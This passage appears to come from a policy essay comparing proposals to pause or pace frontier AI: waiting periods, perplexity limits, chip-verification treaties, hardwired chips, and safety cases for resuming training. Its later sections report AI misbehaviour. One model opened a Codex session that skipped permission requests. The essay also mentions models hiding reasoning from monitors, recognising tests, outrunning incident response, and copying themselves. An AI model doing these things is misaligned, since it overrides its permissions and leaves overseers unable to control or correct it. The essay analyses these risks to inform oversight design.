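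Microsoft has shown that different companies' models can be compared. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The comparison was unusually easy because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI. A shared limit would need a test set that all the companies trusted and none could train on. An outside body would probably have to hold the test set and run the tests, since a company near the limit would benefit from making its model look worse at prediction than it was.

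Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. A regulator can't tell from a score of 0.69 whether a model can break into a bank, so developers would still need the other evaluations that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. No model can predict every token, because people can continue most texts in several sensible ways. If the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's test were 0.60, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, but an equal improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki expects smaller improvements near the lowest possible score to bring larger gains in intelligence. Each new limit might therefore have to be closer to the last, but nobody could say how much closer without knowing that score.

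Some of the past data may be misleading as well. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Even so, perplexity may be useful for judging when models are becoming harder to monitor. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing down their reasoning. If that relationship holds, a perplexity limit would also limit how much reasoning monitors miss. Publishing the scores is risky, though, because companies may compete to lower them and make their models harder to monitor in the process. According to the post, Anthropic has published scores too.

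### How the two designs compare

| | Amodei's waiting period | OpenAI's evolving limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress sets the wait and an agency may extend it; Anthropic sets its own 14 days | Developers agree on shared standards, and society decides how far AI may exceed people |
| What someone must measure | Whether a model advances the frontier, when its training ended, and when it began to help with research | Perplexity, other capabilities, and monitorability |
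| What a breach would look like | A new model helps build its successor too early | A developer passes a limit without adequate safeguards |
| Possible response to a breach | A fine, or a longer wait for the successor | Withdrawal of the model until the safeguards are ready |
| Time overseers gain | A fixed number of days with each model | However long the required safeguards take |

The responses to a breach are suggestions of what would fit each rule, since OpenAI's essay proposes no penalty and Anthropic's 14-day rule is voluntary. Both kinds of breach would be hard to undo. Staff cannot forget a better training method that a new model has already suggested to them, so a longer wait for the successor would probably deter a company more than an order to discard the work. A model past the ceiling can be locked away only while nobody has published or stolen its weights.

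A waiting period delays every generation, including any that turn out to be harmless, while a ceiling has almost no effect on a developer until they reach it, and then may stop them for years. A company may be able to plan for a 75-day wait more easily than for an open-ended one, but a fixed wait can end while a serious problem remains unsolved.

A law could combine a waiting period, which would give people time to study each model, with a ceiling that would stop companies from continuing past a level they could not monitor. Amodei's version already does this in part, since the agency could extend a wait. If the agency could extend it until the developer solved a particular problem, the waiting period would work much like OpenAI's limit.

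### Objections from both sides

Advocates of a pause object that capabilities would keep rising under either rule. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. On that timetable, a 75-day wait might apply to only a few models before a takeover, and developers might not yet have agreed on the first perplexity limit.

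Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks it is possible, or how he would find out that it was not. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. Such a pause would largely remove the concern about authoritarian states, leaving Amodei with only his other two reasons.

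The best reply to the objection is that a modest rule is easier to pass and can become stricter later. An agency that already knew when each company finished its models could extend a 60-day wait much faster than Congress could create a new system after an emergency. But this works only if the agency can act quickly and the first version of the law does not take years to pass. Gould and Bostock's estimates also suggest that the rule would gain little time unless it restricted older models.

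Others think the rules would give the government too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator would become a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects leading companies to keep newcomers out by writing rules that only firms with large legal departments can follow.

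A fixed waiting period would give officials fairly little power, because Congress would set the length and every frontier developer would face the same one. Officials would have more discretion in deciding which models the wait covers and when to extend it. Congress could limit that discretion by capping extensions, requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. These protections would do less to prevent abuse of the power to order a temporary halt, which Amodei also wants. An official could use that power against one company in a dispute that had little to do with safety, and a court might take weeks to intervene.

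Le Pogam's worry about newcomers applies more to risk reports and audits than to waiting. A small company needs many staff to produce hundreds of pages of documentation but hardly any to leave a new model out of its research for 75 days. The wait would also apply only to companies that reached the frontier, which already have to raise enormous sums for chips. OpenAI's limits might even help newcomers, who could catch up while the leaders waited at the limit.

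That possibility worries people who fear losing to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it.

Without a law, companies can also choose not to slow down. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

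## Bringing in rivals and checking that they comply

A pause protects human control only over the systems of developers that take part. When Anthropic delays a training run, its engineers get more time to study Claude, but OpenAI's and Google's agents are no easier to control. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of a serious loss of control in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them loses control is 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one company stops completely. The real reduction would probably be smaller because the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to pause, as Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023.

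### One company, one country or everyone

A single company can also pause only briefly before its American rivals catch up, since its lead over them is rarely more than a few months. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

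Rivals can't easily tell whether a company has really paused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next pretraining run or will see the day it starts. The best evidence is Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October, which disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. That may satisfy investors, but a competitor deciding whether to stop its own training would want stronger evidence.

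A government can make all of its AI companies pause at once. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could begin with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers, leaving none for training.

The US government has shown that it can act quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and had taken it offline by Friday, after the Commerce Department sent a letter restricting foreigners' access to it, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. But the letter only covered who could use one finished model. To enforce a ban on training, officials would have to know what was happening inside the data centres.

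A national pause doesn't stop foreign developers or the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and the LessWrong essay *AI breakout time* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 8 months behind. The two estimates cover some of the same models, since Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight ones. Both are informed guesses and may not account for models that companies have finished but not released.

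If the follower keeps its old speed and the leader continues at a share s of its own, a lead of L months lasts

L / (1 − s)

months. A nine-month lead lasts nine months if the leader stops and 18 if it continues at half speed. It might last somewhat longer, because Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. During an American pause they would have no newer American models to copy. Theft of an unreleased model would shorten the lead.

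A pause by the United States and China would last only until a developer elsewhere caught up. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect that to take a couple of years, but a closer competitor may already exist. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. His estimate may be generous, since he works there. If he is right, a pause that left out the Emirates would give the United States and China only a small part of the time they hoped to gain.

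| Who pauses | What keeps running | Time until an outsider catches up |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Every other developer | A few months |
| All American companies | Foreign developers, open-weight models | About 6 to 12 months |
| The United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere | Developers in other countries | Six months to a couple of years |
| All leading states, with enforcement | Existing models, small permitted training runs, any hidden projects | Depends on how well inspectors find hidden projects |

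Even a pause of one or two years could therefore use up the American lead over China. Lifland concludes that the much longer slowdown he wants probably requires an international agreement.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Countries that distrust each other will agree to a pause only if each can check that the others are complying. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what they might want to check, including the size of a training run, the safety tests a developer has done, and how people use its models. Most proposals start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones.

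The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, which other powerful states could join. Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

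The treaty would then ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. At first, inspectors would stay at the data centres to check that the chips were used only as the rules allowed. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do much of this checking. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and inspectors would interview researchers to enforce this. States could respond to a violation with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project themselves.

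A rough calculation shows what the 16-chip limit achieves. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. A run of C operations on 16 chips therefore takes

C / (16 × 0.4 × 10^15)

seconds. That comes to 18 days for 10^22 operations and five years for 10^24. A small group of chips could secretly do a run that needed approval, but it could not do a forbidden one in any useful time. Ten such groups working together would need about six months, if linking them cost no efficiency. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, which would fill over 6,000 such groups.

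The treaty would therefore probably detect training runs as large as today's frontier runs, but it would be much worse at detecting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a country that develops better methods on a small secret cluster and then uses them in a large run on monitored chips. Inspectors could look for signs of this in the large run's training data. They could also use software to look for forbidden research in everything people ask AI models to do. But models need few chips to run, so the software would have to cover nearly every cluster and read the world's conversations with AI.

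Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. The 10^24 limit is also strict. They estimate that DeepSeek used about four times that much computing for its R1 model, so a newcomer could not legally train a model with as much computing as R1, which is already well behind today's frontier.

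### Chips that cannot train

The "hardwired pause" is meant to reduce the need for inspection by changing the chips. More than two dozen researchers proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips useful only for running approved ones. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became available. The pause might last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training methods improve.

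The new chips would restrict the operations that training requires. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that they could also block any model that had not passed safety standards. In the most extreme version, engineers build a single model's weights into the chip. Such chips exist, but few people want them because they will be out of date in months. They would be a much better investment during a long pause.

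Governments would have little trouble detecting forbidden chip production. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print advanced chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML's mirrors come from one German supplier. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that nobody could build a hidden factory for frontier chips today.

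Existing chips are harder to control, because governments first have to find them. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, expects tax records to help, since a business that spends $10 million on computers will want to claim the deduction. He also told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Anyone who wanted to go well beyond Astra would have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else.

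That protection works only if training methods improve little. Suppose Astra's successor needs ten times as much computing as Astra did, or about a million chips of the same kind for several months. If efficiency triples every year, the same run will need about 4,100 chips after five years and 17 after ten. If efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year, the run will still need about 73,000 chips after ten years. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if research slows a great deal, and that slowdown is not guaranteed if chips keep running existing models. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on methods through inference alone.

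Restricting the new chips to approved models would also help prevent their use in secret reinforcement learning. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, as the model attempts tasks. Someone with a small hidden stock of training chips could run that part on the new chips. But each round of training changes the model, so chips restricted to approved models would not run the next version.

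The costs would fall mainly on companies that want to build new models, and on their customers. Eichengreen and colleagues concede in the English version of their article, published in Mint, that the owners of existing models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. Their proposal would allow internationally run "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips openly for declared projects.

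Retiring the old chips would also reduce the overhang. But the researchers studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might get China interested.

### Enough time to catch a violator

*AI breakout time* takes its main idea from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Under the paper's proposed limit on AI, a well-resourced violator starting from permitted models would need two to three years to reach a dangerous capability, defined as full recursive self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological attacks on people.

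Leaving enough time to catch a violator can require a much lower ceiling than just forbidding dangerous models would, because progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Suppose it takes 12 months to get from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous model and six months to cover the rest. Ceilings at 60% and 80% would both forbid dangerous models, but the lower one leaves 18 months to catch a violator instead of six.

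Estimates of the breakout time could be badly wrong, so the limit needs a margin. If B is the estimated breakout time, e is how many times too long the estimate might be, d is the time needed to notice a violation and r is the time needed to stop it, the limit is safe when

B / e > d + r

If noticing and stopping each take six months and the estimate might be three times too long, B has to exceed three years. This is close to the essay's reasoning, which aims for three years in order to be confident of at least one.

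The author thinks current frontier models are only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement, and so would probably destroy the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models. Violators could still start from open-weight models, which at the current pace would be roughly 18 to 32 months from full recursive self-improvement. That barely reaches the target, so tighter limits on chips would have to provide the remaining margin. As a loose example of the trade-off, the author suggests that stopping at an older model might allow twice as many chips for the same breakout time.

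The proposal would also let authorities lower the ceiling if someone leaked a better training method. This is sensible in principle, but a company might then have to delete a model its customers depended on because of someone else's leak. Other countries also couldn't be sure the company had deleted it, since verifying the deletion of a model's weights is an unsolved problem, according to Barnett. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

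| Design | What it would detect | What it could miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Large training runs, large groups of chips | Research on small hidden clusters | Intrusive inspections, limits on research, benefits of better AI |
| Hardwired pause | Production of training chips, large fleets of old ones in use | Unregistered old chips, runs that shrink as methods improve | New chip designs, market power for owners of existing models |
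| Breakout time | Nothing by itself; it gives inspectors time to detect violations | Errors in the estimate, secret copies of weights | Loss of useful models, a ceiling that may fall without warning |

Breakout time is a way of choosing a limit, so governments could combine it with either the hardwired pause or the MIRI agreement. The hardwired pause looks easiest to police in its early years, and the MIRI agreement covers research, which becomes more important later.

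### The closing window

All these designs assume that governments can find most of the chips and that nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, argued in August 2026 that these conditions may not last. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, help to build one that could, or become such a model after modification.

Chips are his first concern. Most are in a few large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading others more widely. The number of chips that governments cannot track is what matters, even if it is a small share of the total. If 5% of chips remain untracked while the total quadruples, the number of untracked chips quadruples too. Governments might make this worse by refusing to let anyone count the chips in military data centres.

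As training methods improve, compliance becomes harder to check because a forbidden run needs fewer chips. Developers are also learning to split training between distant sites, so many small clusters, each of them legal, could together do a forbidden run. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more owners.

Barnett worries most about the models themselves. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, stopping large training runs no longer removes the danger, and officials have to control inference instead. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis made the same point in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, control may become effectively impossible. A model that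 could copy itself and find its own computing power would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report on desperate measures such as shutting down the internet, but even these might not work.

Barnett also expects politics to get harder as people and companies come to depend on AI and AI companies have more money for lobbying. A war between the United States and China would make negotiations almost impossible. He still classes states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, because political opposition can fade. He classes algorithmic progress and dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can take back a published training method, for example.

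Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before it has been trained. Governments might learn that they had passed a point of no return only afterwards, so Barnett wants them to prepare now, without committing themselves to a pause. He recommends that they

- find existing stocks of AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips
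- keep chip production concentrated, by controlling exports of the equipment that makes them
- pay for research on devices that can tell training from inference and withstand attack by a state
- require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protect whistleblowers
- exchange information with China about data centres and AI progress

These steps have drawbacks, though much smaller ones than a pause. Limiting chip sales would make small companies depend on the large ones that rent out chips. Export controls keep production concentrated for now but give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which it has been trying to do.

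People who doubt that AI development should slow down support some of the same measures. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, but they still want governments to develop verification technology, learn more about automated research and prepare for diplomacy, because these steps would be useful even if the feared risks never appeared. They would also extend the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. Barnett's argument for preparing is therefore persuasive even to people who reject a pause, and most of the measures he lists are justified even if he has only a modest chance of being right.

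### Authoritarian states

Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first is strongest against a pause that only democracies join. If American companies stopped for a year, a Chinese company might overtake them, and its government could then use the most capable AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or war. The American companies would have given up their lead for a year of safety research on models that were no longer the most dangerous.

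A treaty might not solve this. American employees can talk to reporters and sue their employers, while Chinese employees run much greater risks if they reveal a government project. Checks that rely on interviews and whistleblowers would therefore probably expose American violations more often than Chinese ones. Governments on both sides may refuse to open military sites. And if the agreement broke down, the side that had cheated would be ahead.

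Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a discouraging precedent. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified, and four more, including Pakistan and North Korea, have acquired the bomb since. On this view, American protection did far more than the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because allies that trusted it did not need their own.

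Supporters of a joint pause can accept much of this. They want China to stop as well, so the argument that a pause by the United States alone would let China overtake it does not apply while the agreement holds. If the agreement fails, Lifland would have the United States resume development and try to slow China down. Physical checks on chips and electricity also treat the two sides more equally than interviews do. If China really has less AI hardware than one American company, it would struggle to hide a project large enough to take the lead, at least in the early years.

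Eichengreen and colleagues argue that four new nuclear powers in more than half a century could also count as a success, and they think an agreement is worth trying. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The supply chain for AI chips also has narrower bottlenecks than the one for nuclear materials. *AI breakout time* reports that American allies, Russia and China can generally each supply the parts for uranium centrifuges, but only ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips.

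An AI treaty would, however, have to work better than the nuclear one, because the world has survived nine nuclear powers but might not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence. Even a good verification system, which can show that the other side is complying, cannot keep the next government from withdrawing. The Iran agreement, for example, collapsed for political reasons that had little to do with its technical design.

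Amodei is right that a long pause by the United States alone would probably give away its lead. His case against a verified joint pause is weaker. Ramos notes in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that Amodei himself called in September for international cooperation that includes China. Calling a pause infeasible is mostly a judgement about politics, and Holliday agrees that political willingness may be the hardest part. But political will can change quickly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that governments have made efforts on this scale before when they had the will.

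### Who would gain power

A pause also gives power to whoever is ahead when it starts and to whoever enforces it. Bellamy told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze the company with the strongest model would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects especially to a slowdown that the leading companies arrange among themselves. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

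Gabriela Ramos similarly objects to oversight by an industry-run body. She argues that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

A pause set by law would avoid the antitrust problem and leave the decision to elected officials. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that companies could easily write such a law for their own benefit. He argues in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and most people in it are wary of the industry. Regulators could also let smaller companies catch up to the leaders' level, though they would then have to inspect each company that did. Price controls or compulsory licences could limit what the leaders earned from their position.

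Governments' power is harder to limit. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would largely decide who may train advanced AI, and they could use force against those who disobeyed. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the current race creates more. Their design lets each of the two countries verify compliance independently, so neither has to trust the other's inspectors, but it gives everyone else less protection against those two governments.

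The danger grows with the length of the pause, because inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller machines as training requires less computing power. A government that ran such a system for ten years could end up with far more power over its citizens than voters agreed to at the start. Any long pause should therefore limit what inspectors may look at and set a date when their powers expire unless legislators renew them.

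### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither government supports a pause. Both have refused to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reported in November 2026. According to NPR, President Trump has called fears of AI endangering humanity overblown and has written of a slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China". His administration will still restrict a particular model when it sees a security problem, as its action against Fable in June shows.

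Some American politicians want to go further. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, includes an emergency power to shut down AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a ban on building more AI computing power in the United States and on related exports. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants to negotiate a freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that AI will not escape human control.

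China's top diplomat has said Beijing is speeding up work on a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Such a body could give China and the United States somewhere to negotiate, but cooperating on AI falls far short of agreeing to stop training it. Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, and their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

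Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two countries would pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor compared the plan's picture of world leaders setting politics aside to a fairy tale. Barnett also thinks leaders are unlikely to accept the necessary inspections today, but might if they came to believe the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

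## Deciding when a pause can end

If the United States and China agreed to stop frontier training for a couple of years, they would have to agree on how to start again. They could set a date in advance, though training might then resume before the work was done, or they could wait until developers had shown that they were ready, in which case the pause might never end.

### Dates and conditions

Ending a pause on a fixed date requires no judgement and lets everyone plan ahead, but the date may arrive before the safeguards are ready. If researchers need to finish five pieces of work, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, there is only a 33% chance that all five will be. A developer that mainly wants to resume can also do very little of this work and wait for the date.

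An evidence-based ending is a form of if-then commitment in which training stays off until the required safeguards exist. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can accept such a rule without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. For example, Amodei and Lifland disagree about how many years alignment research needs, but they might agree on a test of whether it had succeeded.

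The standard may turn out to be impossible to meet, or reviewers may keep raising it. They may also approve a developer by mistake, especially if it can keep applying. If they wrongly approve an unprepared developer 10% of the time, and it applies every three months for two years, the chance that it gets through is

1 − 0.9^8

or about 57%. This assumes that each review is independent. Reviewers could lower the risk by refusing to look at a new application until the developer had fixed the problems they found in the last one.

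A pause can also combine the two methods, as Anthropic's delay to January does, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Any combined rule must specify what happens if the reviewers cannot agree by the date. If training resumes by default, supporters of the pause have to prove that it is still dangerous; otherwise, developers have to prove that it is safe.

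### What a safety case for training would contain

In other industries, a safety case usually supports a decision to put a system into use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both tie a safety case to a particular context. A case for training a model on a cluster with no internet connection therefore does not cover the same model with a connection. For a training run, the main claim might be that the developer can continue to the next checkpoint in a specified environment without an unacceptable risk of serious harm.

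*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways developers can support such a claim. They can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI has said that Astra may have critical hacking abilities, so it can hardly make the first argument about hacking and has to rely mainly on safeguards and alignment.

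In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI describes the evidence it would want. On alignment, people and AI agents would check the training data and tasks so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating. Developers would also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they must stop. The software that grades the model's work would not have access to its written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide its thinking.

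For containment, developers would let intermediate versions of the new model attack the sandboxes and every service the model could reach during training. They would store records of agents' actions where nobody can overwrite them. For monitoring, they would need a live system that misses very little and, when it finds something serious, alerts a member of staff and automatically pauses the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that all this applies only to reinforcement learning. Internal use and release would need separate cases.

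Under the guidelines, the developer would also seek dissenting views, including through pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The developer would list the remaining risks and make sure it could return to an earlier version. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run.

Mowshowitz would also give the company's board and some of its technical staff the power to object, so that it is not limited to one level of management. He also worries about relying on lists of risks, because they leave out risks nobody has thought of. He calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but does not think following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced AI safe to train.

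### One claim, worked through

Suppose OpenAI claims that its monitoring would catch any unauthorised action in time to prevent serious harm. Under its August rules, the alert and the response together can take up to an hour. The claim therefore has at least four parts.

| What must be true | Evidence from current models | What a stronger model could change |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers everything the model does with tools | Records of which jobs OpenAI monitors | It may find a route that nobody thought to cover |
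| The monitor recognises the action | Staged incidents, replays of real ones | It may plan more without writing anything down, or recognise a staged incident |
| The activity stops within an hour | Unannounced drills, response times in real incidents | It may have passed the work to other agents by then |
| Serious harm takes longer than an hour | Timed attacks on test systems | It may work faster |

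Some of the evidence for the second part comes from OpenAI's replay of its long-running model's misbehaviour. The new monitor missed some actions that OpenAI judged to be minor. In one of them, the model opened a second session of the coding tool Codex, in a mode that skips the usual permission requests, to reach another program. That may have been harmless in this model, but a more capable one could do much more with the same trick. The developer would have to explain why a previously minor miss would still be minor.

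The September incident is evidence on the third part. Staff took two and a half hours after the alert to stop the agent, so the claim would have been false for any harm the agent could do in that time.

All four parts have to hold at once. If the monitor covers 99% of activity, recognises 97% of the unauthorised actions it covers, and staff stop 95% of those in time, the share of actions they stop is

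0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.91

About 9% of unauthorised actions would get through, even though each figure looks good separately.

The developer then has to estimate how much worse these figures would be with a stronger model. If the monitor misses 2% of staged incidents with Sol and 4% with Astra, a cautious developer would assume at least 8% for the next generation. The developer also has to account for speed. If Astra needs three hours to do serious damage, a one-hour response is fast enough. A model that works four times as fast would need only 45 minutes, so the response would come too late and the claim would fail, even if the monitor noticed every attempt.

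Testing intermediate versions of the new model makes these estimates more reliable. The developer only has to predict what will happen between one checkpoint and the next, and can stop if the results are worse than it predicted. But an intermediate version might also behave well because it recognises the tests.

The monitor may itself be an AI model. OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Two monitors that each miss 10% of incidents will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same incidents. A case that relies on several AI monitors therefore needs evidence that they fail in different ways.

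Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a system is safe should also say what would show that it is not. Here, the developer could state that its claim no longer holds if the monitor misses more than 5% of staged incidents or if staff take more than an hour to stop one.

### What companies have promised

Existing company policies are much less precise. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and supported the scores with quotations and reasons. In their view, a good framework specifies the safeguards that a given level of risk requires and commits the company to pausing if it cannot provide them.

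Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from adopting peers' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

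Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. All 12 scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Nobody can tell when a company should be allowed to restart if it has not said what would make it stop.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For example, a company with a vague policy may still pause when something goes wrong. The scores also involve judgement, and companies get credit for making a commitment whether or not it is a good one.

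California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage precise promises, because a company can break a promise to pause at a 5% miss rate much more easily than a statement that it "may consider" pausing.

In February 2026, two months after it received the highest score in the assessment, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, one of the commitments that matter most here. Under its revised policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

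The change is reasonable in that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception could apply most of the time. If every company had the same exception, several could reach a dangerous level together and none would have to stop. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies might collectively weaken their standards if they measured risk relative to their competitors.

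Anthropic has still paused some of its work twice since then. It has shown it is willing to stop without a firm commitment to do so, but outsiders cannot predict when it will stop again. OpenAI has moved towards more formal rules. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

### Whether a pause would ever end

Opponents of a pause fear that a temporary halt could become permanent. Some participants in the 2023 debate were unsure about a brief pause but thought it might lead to an indefinite one. Officials' incentives make this plausible. People will blame an official who approves a training run that ends in disaster, but nobody can identify the patients a cancelled model would have helped cure, so it is safer for the official to ask for more evidence.

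If the pause became permanent, people would lose whatever advanced AI could have done for medicine, science and living standards. Some opponents also think that only a very oppressive world government could keep a pause going for long. A supporter replied that the pause would more likely collapse, because people and states would almost certainly give it up before they accepted such a government.

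Manheim and others who want lasting restrictions would still allow safe types of AI. Such restrictions have been compared to a ban on testing nuclear weapons, which still lets scientists learn enough in laboratories to build better power plants. Supporters also argue that governments should build the ability to stop AI development before they need it, because they may be unable to build it by then.

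Some opponents of a pause would accept permanent rules against dangerous AI if anybody knew how to write them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether advanced systems will be unsafe unless researchers get a lot of extra time. People who think so want developers to prove safety first, while those who expect safety research to keep up with capabilities see little reason to wait for proof.

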